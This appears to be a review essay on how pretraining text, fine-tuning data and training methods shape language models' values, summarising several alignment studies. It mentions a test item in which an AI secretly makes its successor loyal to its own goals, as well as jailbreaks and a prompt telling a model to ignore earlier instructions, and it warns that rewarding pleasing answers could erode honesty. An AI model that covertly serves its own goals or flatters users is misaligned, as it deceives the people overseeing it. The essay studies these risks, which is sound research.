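Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a model writes eight answers, six of them A and two B, and only B earns a reward of 1. Each B then has an advantage of 1.73 and each A of −0.58. If all eight answers are the same, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from that prompt. For a model that answers A 99% of the time, this happens on 92% of prompts.

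The older method *proximal policy optimisation*, or PPO, also trains a model on its own answers. The rewards usually come from a second model that predicts which answers people prefer, and PPO penalises the first model for moving away from its starting point.

With SFT and DPO, a researcher can keep the examples the same and change the loss. With GRPO, two models that start with different preferences write different answers, so they learn from different data even if the prompts and the reward function are the same. Changing the reward also changes the answers the model later writes. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues point out that in reinforcement learning, the model's actions affect the data distribution that shapes it. An experimenter can still vary the prompts and the reward separately, but can no longer vary the data and the objective separately.

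### Documents about AI in the pretraining text

Web text contains a lot about AI, including research on how it might go wrong and discussion of films in which it does. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether this text affects how a model behaves as an AI assistant. They trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens, using the same architecture and objective and varying only the text about AI. One model learned from ordinary web text. Another learned from web text after a filter removed most documents about AI, which made up about 9% of the pretraining text. The other two learned from the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices. The AI systems behaved well in one model's synthetic documents and badly in the other's.

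The researchers then gave each model 4,174 questions, each describing a situation with two options. One option was *misaligned*, meaning that it would serve an AI's own goals against the wishes of the people in charge. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make it follow the developers' specification or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own objectives. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions, and the researchers wrote none for the rest.

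| Change to the training text | Misaligned choices, covered questions | Misaligned choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing text about AI, and it also worked on questions the documents did not cover. Next-word prediction should produce roughly this result, because a model playing an AI assistant predicts what such an assistant would do, and its default depends on the mix of AI systems in its training text, as with the honest and crooked car dealers. Tice and colleagues measured only behaviour, so their results don't show whether the documents changed the models' value concepts or only their predictions about how an AI would behave.

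All four models then received the same post-training: SFT on about two million conversations and DPO on 270,000 pairs. When prompted to be a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned option on 34% of the covered questions, and the one trained on good examples on 9%. That gap of 25 points was down from 36 before post-training. Surprisingly, the model trained on bad examples now made fewer misaligned choices than the one trained on ordinary text. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make such behaviour easier for post-training to target.

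The safety examples used in post-training mostly concerned misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, while the test concerned AI systems that deceive people or seek power. Different post-training might therefore have shrunk the gap further. The experiment also had only one training run per condition.

The good examples also worked when they were added late in pretraining. After post-training, a model that saw them throughout pretraining made misaligned choices 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.2% for a model that saw them only in the last 1% of pretraining.

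### The same comments, early or late

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, found that timing mattered more. They inserted first-person comments into about 10% of their pretraining documents. A language model wrote each comment after reading the document up to that point and judging it against a written constitution. A marker before each comment signalled that the assistant was speaking. The comments averaged 53 tokens and lengthened the training text by about half a per cent.

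The main models had 3 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens. One trained on the comments throughout pretraining, another trained on the same comments only in *midtraining*, the final stage of pretraining, and a third never trained on them. All of them then went through the same SFT on 300,000 conversations, in which the assistant's answers also included first-person reflections on the constitution.

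The early comments helped most when the models had to pick the option that complied with the constitution. They also helped with moral dilemmas that the training had never targeted. On these dilemmas, the early model chose the risky option 19 percentage points less often than the late model and 18 points less often than the model without comments, so late comments did not help. In a smaller experiment, with a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, these gaps were only about 4 and 2 points. Late comments worked at least as well as early ones for resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get harmful answers out of a model.

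The gain on the dilemmas also depended on post-training. When the researchers kept the SFT prompts but used ordinary answers instead of ones that matched the comments, the early model's particular advantage on the dilemmas did not appear. Pretraining teaches the model many characters, including one with certain values, and post-training has to connect the assistant to that character, a step the researchers call *persona binding*. Results on the constitution questions and jailbreaks depended much less on whether the answers matched the comments.

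Another test shows that some of the content did come from pretraining. The researchers removed every SFT example that cited a given article of the constitution. The early model still cited the missing articles 21% as often as it did after full SFT, while the model without comments never cited them.

These tests all measure behaviour. The study came closest to measuring features when it removed the direction in the models' activity linked to refusing requests. Every model then became easy to jailbreak, but the early ones kept their lead on the constitution and the dilemmas. Their choices therefore depend on more than that direction, though the test doesn't identify what else.

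A smaller experiment changed the loss and kept the text the same. The model was still given harmful documents with comments in them, but the loss counted only its predictions of the comments. It did hardly better on the constitution questions than a model trained without comments. This complicates the result on timing, because the late model was also given each document with its comment but not trained to predict the document. The early model may have benefited from learning a document and a judgement of it together, as well as from learning them early.

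The two pretraining studies may also disagree because they tested different things. Tice and colleagues used many questions that closely resembled their documents, whereas the dilemmas in the other study had no counterpart in its comments. Late training may be enough for situations like those in the added text, and early training may matter more for unfamiliar ones. Neither study tested this directly.

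### Documents and question–answer pairs

Developers can also teach a model a value after pretraining and choose what form the training data takes. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, tried two ways of teaching compassion for animals to copies of Llama 3.1 8B that could already follow instructions. Some copies learned from invented reports in which institutions and AI systems take animal welfare into account, and others learned from questions with compassionate answers. Each copy saw roughly 2,500 examples. Another language model then graded their answers to 26 questions on subjects such as farming and wildlife management.

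| Ordinary SFT afterwards | Score after documents | Score after question–answer pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 examples | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 examples | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The first row is weaker evidence for documents than it looks, because the documents and pairs differed greatly in length, and training scored every word of the documents but only the answers in the pairs. As a result, the document model learned from 5.12 million tokens about compassion, 27 times as many as the 0.19 million for the model trained on pairs. Brazilek and Tidmarsh acknowledge that they can't attribute the difference to the form of the examples alone, and they measured only behaviour.

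The last row is more informative because the advantage disappeared after a modest amount of unrelated training, whereas the effect in *Alignment Pretraining* survived far more training. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that the order matters, because they added documents to a model that had already had instruction training. Order is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since ordinary SFT also sharply reduced compassion in another of their experiments, which started from a base model. The amount of text may also matter, as even the late version of *Alignment Pretraining* used about 500 million synthetic tokens, roughly a hundred times as many as the animal documents.

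In the experiment with the base model, SFT reduced compassion but reinforcement learning with GRPO did not, although both trained the model for general helpfulness and not for concern for animals. This could be because SFT trains the model to imitate other people's answers, which rarely mention animals, while GRPO starts from the answers the model already gives.

The documents never mentioned human welfare, but the model trained on them became more compassionate towards people than a model trained on documents about urban density. This fits the evidence that training a model on one value also changes other values it represents similarly, although Brazilek and Tidmarsh did not examine the model's representations.

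### Eleven opinion mixtures and five training paths

None of these experiments tested a range of datasets under a range of training methods. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) did so in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, using opinions from American surveys. They compared two groups at a time, such as Democrats and Republicans, and kept only questions on which the majorities of the two groups leaned opposite ways. They wrote 25 rewordings of each question in half of this set to use in training. They then made eleven versions of the training set, in which the first group's share of the answers ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points.

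The study trained three base models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on these sets using five training sequences. Each sequence began with SFT, which taught the models the answer format, and some continued with DPO, GRPO or both. Every stage before the last used a balanced mixture unless the experiment required otherwise. The study repeated the whole procedure for political party, education and religion.

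The *agreement score* measures which group a model sides with:

agreement = answers matching group 1 / (answers matching group 1 + answers matching group 2)

The *amplification score* measures how far agreement overshoots p, the share of group 1's opinions in the training set. It equals agreement − p if p is above 0.5, and p − agreement if p is below 0.5. Suppose 70% of the training answers are Democratic, and on 100 questions the model gives 88 Democratic answers, 10 Republican ones and 2 that match neither group. Its agreement is 88/98, or 0.90, so its amplification is 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20, or 20 points. A model that always gave the larger group's answer would average 25 points over the unbalanced mixtures from 10% to 90%.

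The table averages amplification over the three models and three attributes, for questions whose rewordings appeared in training:

| Path | Average amplification |
|---|---|
| SFT | 15.4 points |
| SFT, then DPO | 16.5 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 8.9 |
| SFT, then GRPO, then DPO | 12.9 |
| SFT, then DPO, then GRPO | 4.4 |

The averages differ by about 12 points across paths, less than 4 across the three models, and less than 3 across the three attributes, so the path mattered most. On questions that training did not cover, agreement still moved with the mixture but less than proportionally, and the average amplification was negative for every path.

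Part of the amplification comes from scoring only a model's top answer. A model that assigns 60% probability to the Democratic answer on every question has learned a 60% mixture perfectly, but its top answer is always Democratic. Liu and colleagues still found amplification when they used the full probabilities, but doing so may change the ranking of the paths. So the table is good evidence that the path matters, but weaker evidence about which path is best. Models that learned to write out their reasoning before answering stayed much closer to the mixture.

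The order of DPO and GRPO made a large difference. The researchers suggest that DPO makes models confident, so the answers they then write during GRPO are nearly all alike and provide little to learn from.

### Removing a preference

Liu and colleagues tested how well more training can undo a preference, starting from eleven versions of Llama 3.1 8B that ranged from wholly Republican to almost wholly Democratic. A second round of SFT, on a mixture between 40% and 60% Democratic, could bring all of them to equal agreement with both parties. DPO on a balanced mixture left the models close to where they had started, and the most partisan ones needed a clear majority of opposing opinions to become neutral.

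The loss formulas predict this pattern. SFT pulls the model towards the proportions in the latest data, while DPO multiplies the model's existing odds. With β at 0.1, as in this experiment, a model with odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of one answer reaches even odds only when two-thirds of the preference pairs favour the other. Under GRPO, a model earns no reward for an opposing answer it never gives, and some training paths with GRPO could not make the most partisan models neutral with any data mixture.

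Two models with the same agreement score can still differ in how firmly they hold a preference. The next table covers models that ended up favouring Democratic answers after two stages of training, and gives the share of those answers that each intervention turned into Republican ones:

| Preference after the first stage | Prompt to ignore earlier instructions | Steering the activity | Scaling down the last stage's weight changes |
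|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 39% | 30% | 13% |
| Democratic | 14% | 8% | 1% |
| Republican | 2% | 5% | 59% |

The models in the last row resisted prompts and steering, but their preference depended heavily on the last stage's weight changes. Someone who looked only at their answers would not know this. The study measured almost everything through behaviour. Its steering test altered the models' internal activity, but the researchers did not compare the features that different paths produced.

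### Whether methods change features or only their use

*Value Drifts* supports the finding that the method matters, and it too measured only behaviour. It followed Llama and Qwen models through post-training and found that SFT set their stances early, even when the data had another purpose. Of the conversations on the tested topics, 72% were neutral in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot exchanges, and 67% were supportive in Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions. On immigration, a Llama model became much more neutral after training on WildChat and somewhat more supportive after training on Alpaca.

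Preference training on two popular datasets then changed the stances very little. The chosen and rejected answers in those datasets differed mostly in style, such as length or tone, so the pairs contained little information about values. The researchers then wrote 9,453 pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it, and the effect depended on the training method. When the supporting answers were the chosen ones, the Llama model's probability of supporting immigration rose by 0.53 under DPO. It rose by 0.15 under SimPO, a variant of DPO that drops the frozen copy of the starting model and trains the chosen answer to score higher than the rejected one by a fixed margin. It did not change under PPO, probably because PPO penalizes moving away from the starting model. Models moved further when the researchers weakened that penalty.

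These differences could arise even if every method left the model's features unchanged and altered only how strongly they affect its answers. In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) examined the models' internals. They trained three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters with six methods on versions of UltraFeedback, a collection of rated answers. Besides PPO, DPO, SimPO and GRPO, they used KTO, which learns from single answers marked good or bad, and ORPO, which adds a preference term to the SFT loss.

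To compare features before and after training, they used a *crosscoder*. This is a sparse autoencoder that learns one list of features for two models, with a direction w₀ for each feature in the original model and a direction w₁ in the trained one. For each feature they computed the angle between the two directions and the trained model's share of their combined length:

ρ = ‖w₁‖ / (‖w₀‖ + ‖w₁‖)

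A feature that training did not change has a ρ of 0.5 and an angle of zero. A feature that training weakened has a lower ρ, and one found only in the trained model has a ρ close to 1.

Every method preserved most of the original features but changed the geometry differently. DPO rotated many shared features, and ORPO weakened them. In the Llama and Qwen models, both methods made it harder to distinguish preferred answers from rejected ones with a linear probe. KTO and GRPO made this easier, and PPO and SimPO left it about the same. The third model, SmolLM3, did not follow all of these patterns. ORPO also lowered the Llama model's score on a conversation test from 6.33 to 2.12, so some of the changes it caused may reflect general damage to the model.

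This is direct evidence about features, but less direct about values. The probe detected which answers raters preferred in UltraFeedback, and *Value Drifts* found that the paired answers in that dataset differ mostly in style. The probe may therefore have detected good writing rather than values. The starting models had also already had instruction training, and Sinha and colleagues did not remove or alter features to see whether the answers depended on them.

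Studies of SFT also find internal changes. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) reports that the features SFT alters depend on the task and the layer, and that safety training has its own pattern across layers. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) reports that training on a narrow subject changes a model's activity in ways that let researchers identify the subject. Both studies measured features, but neither settles whether post-training creates value concepts.

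Post-training therefore seems to keep most existing features but change their strength, direction and influence on answers, in ways that depend on the method. This is probably true of many value concepts too, since base models already represent several moral concerns. A better test would be to compare the features behind the opinions of models that differ only in data or method, such as those from the opinion experiment, then remove those features and check whether the answers change.

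### Consequences for developers

These experiments suggest that developers should check which values their SFT examples express, including examples meant only to teach a format. Preference pairs can teach a value only if the two answers differ in it. Developers trying to reverse a preference can expect SFT to follow the new data and DPO to retain some of the old preference. Mixing in old examples may help protect a value during later training. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, training on 60,000 chemistry examples weakened the models' values, and adding 3,000 of the earlier safety examples largely restored them.

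Evidence from a larger commercial model supports the same conclusion. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* reports that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties seem to come from pretraining and SFT together, rather than from later stages such as reinforcement learning. The researchers don't extend this finding to other model families.

Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?* reports that deleting the training examples that show an unwanted trait often works surprisingly poorly. One possible reason is that a model can pick up a trait from examples that don't show it. In the opinion experiment by Liu and colleagues, small models trained on a larger model's answers to questions on mathematics, general knowledge and common sense picked up its political, educational or religious leaning. None of the questions asked for an opinion, so a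 filter that looks for opinions would have kept those examples.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion, that aligning AI requires a scientific understanding of how data shapes a network's internal structure. They argue that two networks can fit the same data equally well and behave differently elsewhere, and that even data which single out the right behaviour may not be enough. They support this with a result about Bayesian learning. Let u be a simple solution that is slightly wrong and v a complex one that is right. After n examples, the log odds in favour of the simple one are approximately

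n (ℓᵥ − ℓᵤ) + (λᵥ − λᵤ) log n

where ℓ is a solution's average loss and λ measures its complexity. Suppose the right solution has a loss lower by 0.001 and a complexity higher by 10. The wrong one is then more probable until there are about 117,000 examples. Ordinary training isn't Bayesian learning, but in one experiment with small transformers it also moved towards a simpler solution before a more complex one.

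The formula doesn't determine whether the simple solution is the misaligned one. John Wentworth's hope for alignment by default depends on the simple solution being to use an existing concept of human values. Whether it is depends on which concepts the network learned in pretraining and how easily it can use them, which is a good reason to study features as well as behaviour.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues consider the objections that trial and error may be enough, as it has been for making models more capable, and that the understanding they want may be out of reach. They reply to the first that engineers also built early steam engines by trial and error, but needed thermodynamics to make them safe at higher pressures. The experiments on values offer some support to both sides. Several results would have been hard to predict, such as the model that behaved better after post-training because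 it had learned from stories about bad AI. But researchers discovered these results by testing behaviour, and the contrast between SFT and DPO follows from their loss formulas without any knowledge of internal structure. That contrast also means a theory of how data shapes values has to include the training method, since the same opinions can lead to different preferences under different methods.

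Reinforcement learning is the largest gap in this evidence. Minder and colleagues note that AI companies already use about as much computation on it as on pretraining, but the study did not test whether its models' values would survive it. A model that starts out honest writes more honest answers, which the reward can then reinforce. If the reward favours pleasing answers instead, reinforcement learning could gradually replace the preference for honesty that earlier training instilled.
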